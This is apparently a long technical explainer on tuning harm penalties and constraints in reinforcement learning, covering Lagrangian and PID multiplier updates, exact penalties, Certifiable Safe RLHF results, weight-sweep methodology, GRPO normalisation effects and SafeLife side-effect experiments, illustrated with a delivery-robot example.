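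With a budget of 0.5 and η = 0.1, a round on the walkway raises λ by 0.15 and a round on the long route lowers it by 0.05. If the robot always takes the better route for the current λ, starting from 1.47 gives:

| Round | λ | Better route | Harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | Walkway | 2 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 1.62 | Long route | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.57 | Long route | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.52 | Long route | 0 | −0.05 |
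| 5 | 1.47 | Walkway | 2 | +0.15 |

This cycle repeats forever. The robot takes the walkway in one round out of four, so its harm averages 0.5 and its return averages 7.75. These are exactly the values the constrained problem requires, but no single round's policy has them. The finished robot never takes the walkway if training stops after round 4, and always takes it if training stops after round 5.

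Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the general version. If the updates continue indefinitely and each round uses an optimal policy for the current multiplier, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints, and the return falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin, and its guarantees don't extend to the policy at any particular moment.

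In practice the policy also takes time to respond. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a policy and its multipliers together on the monitoring task, one multiplier passed its tipping point after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

Their remedy is to make the multiplier λ an input to the policy. They train one network to act well for any λ, then keep updating λ while the trained agent runs, so that it records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In a larger monitoring task with four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps. An alternative is to store the policies from every round and pick among them at random, but this is impractical for large networks.

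### PID updates

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation in terms of control engineering. The gradient update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier is therefore still low when harm first exceeds the budget, and still high after harm has dropped.

Their method adds two terms. Leaving out a step that prevents negative values, the multiplier becomes

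λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest increase in harm),

where excess means C − d and the three K values set the strength of each term. The proportional term, with K_P, reacts to a violation at once and fades as soon as it ends. The derivative term, with K_D, raises the penalty while harm is rising, even if it is still within the budget. The integral term remains necessary because the other two vanish when harm settles at the budget, and some penalty has to stay in place to hold it there.

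Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that move around an arena with hazards. In most of the environments, the ordinary update led to oscillation or to overshoot that settled slowly. Raising K_I alone eventually removed the oscillation but lowered returns, because the penalty swung between extremes and interfered with learning the task. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation without lowering returns over a wide range of K_I. A derivative term then prevented the remaining overshoot in the example they show.

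PID updates can't remove the cycle in the table, because the robot there jumps to the better route in every round. Its harm is always 0 or 2, so it can only average 0.5 by switching between routes. A trained network changes more gradually. Suppose the robot instead shifts its probability of taking the walkway smoothly towards the better route. With only the integral term, that probability oscillates around 25% indefinitely. Adding a proportional term makes small oscillations die out, and the robot settles on the mixture. The success of PID updates in experiments therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that no fixed weight singles out the mixture. The changing multiplier steers the policy to the mixture, but a robot trained from scratch at λ = 1.5 could still end up with any probability of taking the walkway.

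### Exact penalties

A different approach keeps the coefficient fixed but charges only for harm above the budget:

score = R − κ × max(0, C − d),

where κ (kappa) is the coefficient. When κ is large enough for the highest-scoring policy to be the solution of the constrained problem, this is an exact penalty. For the delivery robot, each increase in the walkway share p adds 3 points per unit of p. Beyond a share of 25%, it also costs 2κ points per unit. Exceeding the budget is unprofitable if 2κ is greater than 3, which again gives 1.5.

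| Coefficient | Ordinary penalty: walkway share | Return | Penalty above budget: walkway share | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 1.6 | 0% | 7 | 25% | 7.75 |
| 3 | 0% | 7 | 25% | 7.75 |
| 100 | 0% | 7 | 25% | 7.75 |

The tipping point is still there, but overshooting it no longer changes the optimum. A designer needs only a coefficient that is too large, not one that is exactly right. (At exactly 1.5, every share from 25% to 100% ties.)

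Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, state that κ must in general be at least as large as the optimal multiplier. Their version limits expected future harm separately in each state, so κ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier over all states, which they say is intractable to estimate. They set κ to 5 in all six of their tasks and found that it worked well. Because a fixed κ may be too small and training is imperfect, they added a second stage that corrects an action if its predicted harm still exceeds the limit.

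The penalty must apply to average harm. If it instead applies to each shift whose harm exceeds 0.5 units, the penalty for a shift on the walkway is 1.5κ and the mixture loses its advantage. The best policy then switches at κ = 2 from always taking the walkway to never taking it.

Very large coefficients can still disrupt training. With κ = 100, the score rises by 3 points per unit of p just below the budget and falls by 197 just above it. If the robot can only estimate its average harm, the steeper slope above the budget will tend to push it below the budget and keep it there.

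### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply a fixed penalty of this kind to language models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on human preferences scores the responses. They start from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that adds a cost model to score harmfulness and adjusts a multiplier during training. They replace the multiplier with a fixed coefficient on cost above the budget, and the cost model with a classifier they trained on 2,500 prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe.

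Their theorem concerns the optimal policy. They argue that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and the coefficient is at least R_max/ε, that policy's expected cost exceeds the budget by at most ε, and its expected reward is at least that of the best policy within the budget. In the proof, a policy that exceeds the budget by more than ε earns a reward of at most R_max and incurs a penalty of more than R_max, so it scores below 0, while a policy within the budget incurs no penalty and, they assume, scores at least 0.

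That last step fails if the policy within the budget has a negative expected reward, which the theorem allows. The expected reward could be as low as −R_max, so the coefficient has to be 2R_max/ε to cover every case. Even where the original bound holds, it can be much higher than necessary. For the delivery robot, with returns of up to 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound gives a coefficient of 100, but anything above 1.5 keeps harm within the budget.

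Pandit and colleagues use a coefficient of 20 and do not calculate R_max. The original bound then allows an excess of up to R_max/20. Their classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing if R_max is 20 or more. The "certifiable" guarantee therefore applies only to optimal policies with a large enough coefficient, and evidence for the trained models has to come from tests.

The new method did better than Safe RLHF in those tests. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, human evaluators judged 43% of Safe RLHF's responses unsafe, compared with 8.5% of the new method's. In a comparison on 1,172 prompts, evaluators preferred the new method's response for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503.

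Pandit and colleagues also swapped the two changes separately and had people judge the responses to JailbreakBench:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adjusted multiplier | 57% | 47% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed penalty above budget | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adjusted multiplier | 71% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty above budget | 91.5% | 85.5% |

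Changing the penalty used to enforce the limit raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 or 20.5 percentage points, depending on the cost model used to measure harm. Changing the cost model raised it by 14 or 24 points, depending on the penalty, so the choice of cost model mattered slightly more.

The experiments may not have used an exact penalty. The listed budgets are −0.4 and −0.5, which make sense for Safe RLHF's cost model because it is meant to give safe responses negative scores. But the new classifier's scores are never negative, so every response would exceed the budget and the penalty would always apply. Unless training used the classifier's raw output on some other scale, the method was in effect an ordinary penalty with a weight of 20.

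This would fit the results at other coefficients. When Pandit and colleagues varied the coefficient between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. At a fixed 30, the cost model rated every response safe, but many became much less helpful. An ordinary penalty can make the optimal policy less helpful when the coefficient is too large, but an exact penalty shouldn't. Training difficulties could also explain the drop in helpfulness. Either way, Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right coefficient depends on the task, so they still had to choose a weight when they used the fixed penalty.

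### Is a budget easier to choose than a weight?

Somebody still has to choose the constraint's budget and decide what counts as harm. If the delivery robot's sensors miss half of its collisions, a budget of 0.5 lets the robot use the walkway on half of all shifts, and the true harm is 1 unit, twice the intended limit. With a fixed penalty of 2, the same fault led the robot to use the walkway on every shift. The constraint can't correct the measurement error, but under it the error raises harm proportionally instead of switching the robot's behaviour completely.

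A limit on the average can also allow harm that the designer meant to forbid, such as two collisions in a single shift. Du and colleagues explain that a limit on every possible response of a language model is hard to enforce with neural networks, so they and many others limit the average instead. Their cost function can be negative and their limit on its average is zero, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones.

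Some methods track how much of the limit each run has used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this running total to what the agent observes and reduces its reward once it has broken the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that sets the reward to minus infinity at that point, which is meant to keep practically every run within the limit. Under such a rule, a delivery robot with a limit of 0.5 per shift would never take the walkway. The designer also has to judge whether the limit should apply to the average across runs or to every run.

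The case for budgets is that people can state and check them more easily than weights. Paternain and colleagues consider a constrained problem "often considerably simpler" to specify than its weights, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a constraint directly expresses a human safety requirement. A warehouse manager would understand a limit of one collision every two shifts, but not a penalty of 1.5 points per collision. A budget can also stay the same when the task reward is rescaled. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy within a budget unchanged, although the multiplier has to grow tenfold. A designer using a fixed weight would have to notice the change and adjust the weight.

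Checking whether a trained robot stays within its harm budget requires no retraining. If the robot takes the walkway on a random quarter of its shifts, counting collisions over 75 shifts estimates its average harm with a standard error of about 0.1. A similar test of the finished robot cannot show that 1.5 was the right weight.

The argument for constraints is strongest for harms that people can count, such as collisions, and weaker for scores from a trained model. In one of Pandit and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF's cost model rated 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. Their own classifier misjudged 22 of those responses, but in a different test, people found 56 unsafe responses among the 898 that the classifier had passed as safe. A budget of −0.4 on such a scale is no easier to interpret than a weight, and checking it still requires human judges.

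Zhang and colleagues report that agents with a budget close to zero often either fail to improve or still exceed the budget, since a single slip in thousands of steps is enough to exceed it. Paternain and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a budget of exactly zero, because harm can't be negative and so no policy's harm can be below the budget. With a zero budget, the gradient update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. For the two-route robot, the multiplier stops rising soon after passing 1.5. For the robot that earns 7 + √C points, it keeps rising forever, because no finite penalty brings that robot's harm to zero.

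## How should a sweep be run so that the tipping point it reports is real?

Few realistic environments allow an exact calculation, so designers usually have to find a tipping point by training agents at different penalties. The threshold they read off the resulting curve can mislead, because it depends on chance and on where the agents started, and because the training code may change the weight the designer wrote.

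### Defining the switch in advance

The penalty coefficient needed to meet a harm limit depends on the limit, so a designer who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose the threshold. For the delivery robot, the designer might decide before the sweep that a trained robot is harmless if it takes the walkway on none of 300 test shifts. The designer might also decide that a coefficient is sufficient if at least nine in ten robots are harmless at that coefficient and at every larger one tested.

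Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, used a similar rule for a coefficient unrelated to harm. They studied models rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer, which tends to make them give that answer every time. An extra term keeps the answers varied, and its weight determines whether this collapse happens. Their threshold was the smallest weight for which at most half of the cases collapsed at that weight and at each larger weight tested. Checking the larger weights prevents one lucky result from setting the threshold.

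The definition should also specify whether the agent takes its most likely action during the test or samples from its policy. Massiani and colleagues proved that, with an entropy bonus, a finite penalty can make only the most likely action fully safe. If the harm limit is zero, testing the most likely actions can therefore give a threshold even when testing sampled actions gives none.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, registered predictions in a public file before the corresponding runs finished. One was that the largest of three language models would fail last. The middle-sized one did instead, and the public record shows that Wang's explanation came after the result.

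### Narrowing the range

Suppose a designer wants to locate a tipping point between 0.1 and 10 to within 10%. A grid in which each coefficient is 10% larger than the last needs about 49 points, or 490 runs at ten seeds each. Bisection needs about six points. It tests the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. For a perfectly trained delivery robot, it would test 1, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.54 and 1.43, and place the tipping point between 1.43 and 1.54.

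| Search | Coefficients | Runs at ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid in 10% steps | 49 | 490 |
| Bisection | 6 | 60 |
| Nine-point grid, then bisection | 12 | 120 |

Bisection also needs 20 runs to confirm that the two ends of the range behave differently. Its six rounds must run one after another, whereas all the runs in a grid can happen at once.

More seriously, bisection assumes that harm falls steadily as the coefficient rises. Exact optimisation guarantees that harm never rises with the coefficient, but training does not guarantee this. When Hwang and Hwang trained a small network with plain gradient steps, a moderate weight prevented collapse, but at weights of 10 and above the steps became unstable and the policy collapsed again. For this optimiser, they set the initial upper limit of their bisection at 2. After eight halvings, their searches had located the threshold to within about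 3%.

Chance can also send a bisection the wrong way. If 30% of robots trained at some coefficient end up on the walkway, a single run gives the minority result 30% of the time, while a majority of ten runs does so only about 5% of the time. One wrong result puts every later step of the search in the wrong half of the range.

The combined search in the table is a reasonable compromise. Nine coefficients from 0.1 to 10, each 1.78 times the one before, show whether the behaviour changes once or several times. Three bisection steps inside the interval where it changes then give the same precision as six steps over the full range. Another 20 runs with new seeds, ten at each end of the final interval, can reveal whether the bisection kept the wrong half at any step.

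### Why every seed needs its own point

Suppose ten delivery robots differ only in their seeds. Each switches abruptly from the walkway to the long route, but at a different coefficient, the first at 1.1, the second at 1.2, and so on up to 2.0.

| λ | Robots on walkway | Robots on long route | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1.45 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 1.65 | 4 | 6 | 0.8 |
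| 1.85 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2.05 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The average falls in an almost straight line, although every robot causes either 2 units of harm or none. If the designer plots one point per robot, the two groups are obvious.

Good evidence that real training runs can divide like this comes from sweeps over other variables. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add long numbers, using hundreds of seeds. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could add numbers longer than those in training and a group that mostly could not. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped, while the mean rose much more smoothly. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

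A mean across runs can even move in the wrong direction. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size in which mean accuracy fell as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving. In a penalty sweep, average harm could likewise rise because more runs turn out harmful, even if the harm each of those runs causes stays the same. It helps to report the number of harmful runs separately from the harm each one causes.

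Seeds also switch at different coefficients, so even a precise search can't find one threshold that fits them all. Bisection by majority vote would put the threshold for the ten robots between 1.5 and 1.6, where half of them have become harmless, but a designer who wants nine in ten to be harmless needs a coefficient of 1.9. A report should therefore give the interval from 1.1 to 2.0 and the share of harmful robots at each coefficient tested within it.

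Each training run counts as one sample, however many test questions the model answers. Hwang and Hwang tested a language model on 64 multiple-choice questions, and in most runs that collapsed, the model gave the same letter for nearly all of them. They therefore treated each run as one observation rather than 64. Even if ten runs are all harmless, the true share of harmful runs could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05.

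### Harm too rare to see

The same calculation applies to tests of a single trained policy. If each trial causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 1%, so the harm rate could still be about 1% after 300 trials without harm. In general, after n trials without harm, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without harm.

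Small tests can also make a gradual change look like a threshold. With a KL coefficient of 1 and even starting odds, the optimal delivery robot takes the walkway on 1% of shifts at λ = 3.8 and on 0.01% at λ = 6.1. A designer who tests each robot on 100 shifts will usually stop seeing walkway trips around λ = 3.8, but with 10,000 shifts that point moves to around 6.1. The robot's behaviour does not change abruptly at either value, so a report of "zero harm" should include the number of trials.

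### The written weight and the effective weight

Training code often rescales rewards before using them. The effective weight is the influence a component has after this rescaling, and it can be very different from the number in the reward formula.

GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting advantages drive the update. Suppose a group has two answers that differ only in that one causes a unit of harm. Their rewards are r and r − λ, each λ/2 away from the average, and the standard deviation is also λ/2. The advantages are therefore 1 and −1 whether λ is 0.01 or 100. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 0.71 and −0.71.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, this normalisation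 keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

The division does not move the delivery robot's tipping point. In a group with one shift on each route, the walkway gets a positive advantage when λ is below 1.5 and a negative one when λ is above it. But the division makes the push towards the better route as strong at 1.6 as at 3. Without it, the push at 1.6 would be one-fifteenth as strong as at 3. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division for a related reason, that it works as an adaptive step size.

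The same λ can have very different effects in different groups of answers. Suppose λ = 0.01 and two of four answers are correct, earning 1 point each. If one correct and one wrong answer are harmful, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5, so harm lowers an answer's advantage by only 0.02. If all four answers are wrong and one is harmful, harm lowers the advantage by 2.3, about 115 times as much. The balance between these two effects changes as the model gets more answers right.

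Wang measured this effect while training a language model on household tasks in a text-based game. The model received a small extra reward for predicting the next observation, with a coefficient of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 at all three coefficients, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success reached 51.6%, compared with 52.6% when the extra reward was removed as well. In a sweep over only those three coefficients, the prediction reward would have seemed harmful at any size.

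The effective weight of a reward term also depends on where it enters the calculation. Hwang and Hwang used GRPO to train a language model on mathematics problems, with groups of eight answers and a bonus for rare ones. Their theory predicted that preventing collapse would take a bonus coefficient of 0.51 if the bonus was added before GRPO's division, and about 1.4 if it was added afterwards. The measured thresholds were between 0.45 and 0.6 in the first case and between 1.2 and 1.8 in the second. At a coefficient of 0.6, at most 2% of the counted problems had collapsed by the end of any of the six runs that added the bonus before the division, compared with 62% to 77% in each of five runs that added it afterwards.

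The effective weight of a term can depend on the learning rate. In the small network, when the training loss included the term that kept answers varied, the threshold changed by less than 10% over a tenfold range of learning rates. When a separate update with a fixed step size applied that term, the threshold rose almost in proportion to the main learning rate, from 0.095 to 0.89.

### GDPO and other ways of rescaling

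*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related loss of information. Suppose two answers can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one or both. GDPO standardises each reward separately within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results, then rescales across the whole batch of prompts. Before the rescaling, an answer that wins on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that wins on one and ties on the other.

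They compared the two methods on tool use and on mathematics problems with a limit on answer length:

| Model and task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool use | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool use | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Answers over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
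| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

AIME is a competition for strong school students. GDPO did better on most of the tests, but on MATH, an easier set of problems, the 7B model was slightly more accurate with GRPO.

Changing a reward's weight can have little effect even when training distinguishes better between rewards. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed and did not always rise as expected. On AIME, it rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute the weak effect to the length reward being much easier to earn than the accuracy reward. After they changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

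Standardising each reward separately can also move a tipping point. In a group that contains both of the delivery robot's routes, the task rewards and the harm counts each take two values, so standardisation makes the gap between the routes the same size for both. The routes then tie at λ = 1 instead of 1.5, and they would still tie at 1 if the walkway earned 30 extra points rather than 3. A coefficient found under GRPO therefore can't be reused under GDPO.

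No single rescaling is best in every setting. In Wang's household tasks, a variant similar to GDPO avoided total failure but ended below the matched baselines. Dropping the division from GRPO worked for Wang's agent but left Liu and colleagues' tool-using model with 0% of its answers in the correct format.

Code for constrained training has its own rescaling. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe learning algorithms, shows code that subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, then divides the result by 1 + λ. The division leaves the ratio between reward and cost unchanged, so it does not move a tie between two routes. But it shrinks both relative to any term outside the division. At λ = 1.6, a KL term added outside the division with β = 0.1 would act like one with β = 0.26. With even starting odds, the optimal robot would then take the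 walkway on 32% of shifts instead of 12%.

One easy check is to multiply the harm signal by ten and divide its coefficient by ten. The product is the same, so the results should differ only by chance. If they differ substantially, the code is probably rescaling harm separately from the task reward. A more direct check is to record how much each component contributes to the final advantages, along with its raw reward.

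### Starting from both sides

Most sweeps start every run from the same kind of policy, often an untrained one, but starting from two kinds is a better test. The designer trains one policy without a penalty until it is reliably harmful and another with a large penalty until it is reliably harmless, then continues training copies of both at every penalty coefficient in the sweep. If the lowest coefficient that makes the harmful policy harmless is about the same as the lowest that keeps the harmless policy harmless, the threshold does not depend on the starting policy. Otherwise, there are two thresholds, and the outcome between them depends on which policy the run started from.

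No published study appears to have swept a harm penalty from both sides in this way. The closest evidence is Hwang and Hwang's work on the weight that keeps answers varied. Their theory predicts a range of weights in which a varied policy and a collapsed one are both stable, so a small disturbance does not move training from one to the other. In the small network, trained with the AdamW optimiser, policies that started varied stayed varied at weights of 0.20 and above, while those that started collapsed recovered only at 0.28.

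They also changed the weight gradually while training a language model that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The collapsed model recovered at about 0.24 in all four runs as the weight rose, while the varied model collapsed between 0.10 and 0.12 as the weight fell. A researcher who only raised the weight would have reported a threshold at least twice as high as one who only lowered it.

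Training history can also matter for penalties on robot behaviour. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) gave simulated robot arms one reward for the task and another, weighted at 0.25, for smooth, low-effort movement. Agents trained on both from the start succeeded 62.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% for agents that learned the task before the second weight rose to 0.25. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also raises its smoothness penalty gradually, because a large one from the start can stop the agent from choosing rewarding actions. These results concern task success, but they make it likely that a harm threshold would also depend on the order of training.

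Lowering a coefficient after the policy has failed may not help either. In one of Wang's runs, the coefficient of the prediction reward fell gradually to zero, but the failed policy did not recover in the roughly 30 steps that remained. When the coefficient reached zero earlier, while the agent was still improving, the final success rate was 40%.

A gap between the two thresholds may only mean that training was too short. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes agents whose policies stayed the same for a long time, then changed abruptly. In Hwang and Hwang's letter test, some models looked varied for up to 280 of 300 steps before they collapsed. The designer can extend some runs near both thresholds and see whether the gap closes. When Hwang and Hwang quadrupled the length of two runs in the small network, the share of collapsed cases rose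 only from 78% to 84% at one weight and from 3% to 6% at another. More training would therefore probably not have removed that gap.

If each run's KL penalty compares the policy with its own starting policy, the two sweeps have different objectives. They would then have two different thresholds even if training were perfect, like the delivery robot's midpoints of 1.27 from a mostly harmless starting policy and 1.73 from a mostly harmful one. Using the same reference policy in both sweeps removes this cause of the difference.

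### Maps over two weights

A second weight turns the tipping point into a boundary on a map. For a delivery robot with even starting odds, the optimal policy takes the walkway on 1% of shifts when

λ = 1.5 + 2.3β.

A sweep over λ would therefore put the 1% limit at 1.73 if β is 0.1 and at 3.8 if β is 1. Massiani and colleagues found a similar boundary, where the penalty has to grow with the entropy bonus. Mapping the limit across both weights is worthwhile when the designer expects to change the second weight later or does not know which value the final system will use.

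The number of runs rises quickly. With ten values of β and ten seeds per setting, a full grid in 10% steps of λ takes about 4,900 runs. Bisecting λ separately for each β takes about 600, plus the runs needed to check the ends of the λ range.

Adaptive sampling can save more runs. After an initial coarse grid, the designer fits a simple statistical model that predicts the chance of a harmful policy from the two weights. The designer then chooses new weights where that chance is close to 50%, since runs far from the boundary mostly confirm what is already known. After those runs, the designer refits the model and repeats.

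This method has the same main weakness as bisection. It places few runs far from the boundary it has already found, so it could easily miss a second harmful region, like the collapse at very large weights in Hwang and Hwang's network. Setting aside perhaps a fifth of the runs for random points across the whole map reduces that risk.

The method also needs a stopping rule. At reward weights where some seeds produce harmful policies and others produce harmless ones, the predicted chance of a harmful policy stays near 50% however many runs the designer adds. More runs there give a more precise estimate of the share that are harmful but do not make the boundary sharper, so the search should stop when that estimate is precise enough.

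## What do weight sweeps on simulated agents show?

Simulated agents sometimes change their behaviour abruptly as a penalty rises. In the published sweeps, the clearest abrupt changes are from doing the task to doing nothing. Switches from doing the task harmfully to doing it harmlessly are harder to find. Many other results change gradually, at least when researchers average over seeds.

### Steps and slopes in eight robot tasks

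Spoor and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on fixed penalties. They did 2,000 runs in a sweep of 25 coefficients and trained another 480 agents to compare ways of setting the coefficient. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and the whole project took about 57,000 core-hours.

The curves of return against cost have quite different shapes across tasks. In PointCircle1, return falls steeply once cost drops below about 20 but barely changes above that. In PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the curve is steep at costs below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

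Perfect optimisation could not produce the Hopper curve. Paternain and colleagues proved that the best return is a concave function of the cost budget, so the slope cannot get steeper as the budget grows. The curve's shape must therefore come partly from imperfect training, chance or smoothing.

PointGoal1, in which a robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards, shows how much a change in the coefficient can matter. These are the averages for two cost limits:

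| Cost limit | How the coefficient was set | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fixed at 4.67 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 10 | Gradient updates | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| 10 | PID updates | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| 25 | Fixed at 2.31 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| 25 | Gradient updates | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| 25 | PID updates | 24.7 | 30.8 |

In PointGoal1, doubling the fixed coefficient to 4.67 cut the average return by about three quarters, from 23.8 to 5.8, and the cost by two thirds. The spread of the results suggests a steep slope rather than a switch that happened in some seeds and not in others. If every run at 4.67 had returned either 0 or 23.8, an average of 5.8 would imply a standard deviation of about 10. The reported figure is 2.8, so most runs must have ended up in between.

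The results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit, look more like a step. At a fixed coefficient of 0.79, the average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Three runs with a cost of 946 and seven with no cost would give the same average and a similar standard deviation, 434.

The returns at 0.79 fit this split too, averaging 4,089 with a standard deviation of 1,972. At a higher coefficient, where cost was close to zero, HalfCheetah earned 2,862 on average. If seven of the ten runs at 0.79 earned that much, the other three must have earned about 6,950 each, which would give a standard deviation of about 1,870. Some robots had probably learned to run as fast as they could while others kept to the speed limit, but only the results of individual runs could confirm this.

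The coefficient values are hard to transfer to other software because Spoor and colleagues' code rescales the cost gradient to match the size of the return gradient before it applies λ. A coefficient of 2.31 therefore does not mean a penalty of 2.31 points per unit of cost.

This rescaling could also create its own tipping point. If the code measured both gradients exactly and the return could still improve, the two gradients could cancel only at λ = 1, where they are equally strong. In every task, the return gradient would dominate below 1 and the cost gradient above it. However, the coefficients that Spoor and colleagues selected for their cost limits range from 0.07 to 7.95. Sampling noise in the gradients and the smoothing of the scaling factor probably blur the effect.

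### Fixed and adjusted coefficients

Spoor and colleagues compared the three ways of setting the coefficient at two cost limits in each of the eight tasks, for 16 cases in total. Gradient updates kept the average cost within the limit in 12 cases, while fixed coefficients and PID updates each did so in nine. Among the methods that met the limit, gradient updates earned the highest return in seven cases, PID updates in six and fixed coefficients in two. In the remaining case, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three exceeded it.

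These counts are a rough guide because some misses were tiny. In PointGoal1, the fixed coefficient missed the limit of 25 by only 0.5, while its cost had a standard deviation of 1.8 across seeds.

In the four tasks with speed limits, where the cost limit was 25, the fixed coefficients led to average costs between 0.5 and 6.3, while the adjusted coefficients led to costs between 17 and 30. This gap would be expected if cost drops steeply near the chosen coefficient, because a fixed value would end up on one side of the drop, while an adjusted one can steer the policy towards the limit. Errors in reading the coefficient off a smoothed curve could also produce the gap.

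The comparison is weaker evidence about PID updates in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with no derivative term. The step size for accumulated violations was 0.0001. In PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the final excess over the limit was about 17.5. If the code updates the coefficient once per 20,000 steps, an excess of that size would raise it by only about 3 over the whole run, whereas the fixed coefficient for this limit was 4.67. The PID runs may have ended before the penalty was large enough.

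### SafeLife and the switch to inaction

In these robot tasks, the penalty is based on the same harm that the tests measure. Research on side effects deals with a harder case, in which the designer cannot list everything the agent might damage. The penalty then has to discourage change in general, and it may also apply to changes that the task requires.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test environment for this problem, a grid based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many live neighbours it has. The agent earns 3 points for each live cell it adds to a marked area and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Fragile green patterns are often in the way, but damaging them does not change the reward. The test compares where the green cells end up with and without the agent's actions.

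Training on that measure would defeat the purpose of the test, so Wainwright and Eckersley used a cruder penalty. It subtracted λ from the reward for each cell that differed from its starting state and added λ back if the agent restored the cell. In levels without random growth, λ = 1 gave a good compromise between performance and safety, although the agents still caused a lot of damage. At larger values of λ, they tended towards inaction and never completed their goals.

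Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated article from a company that makes software for tracking training runs, reports further SafeLife sweeps. It rates each agent by

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects,

where length is the number of steps the agent takes. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0.

In the pattern-creation task, the sweep produced agents with moderately high reward or low side effects, but none with both. Every agent had a negative score, so doing nothing would have been better. This comparison depends on the weights used in the score. An agent that earned the full reward in 500 steps would score above 0 only if its side effects were below 0.44. If side effects had a weight of 100 instead of 200, that limit would be 0.88, and some of the trained agents might have scored better than doing nothing.

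Pattern removal is easier, and most agents scored well above 0. Below λ ≈ 0.35, the exact size of the penalty made little difference to reward or side effects. Above that value, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to nearly zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No penalty in the sweep produced an agent that removed the patterns carefully.

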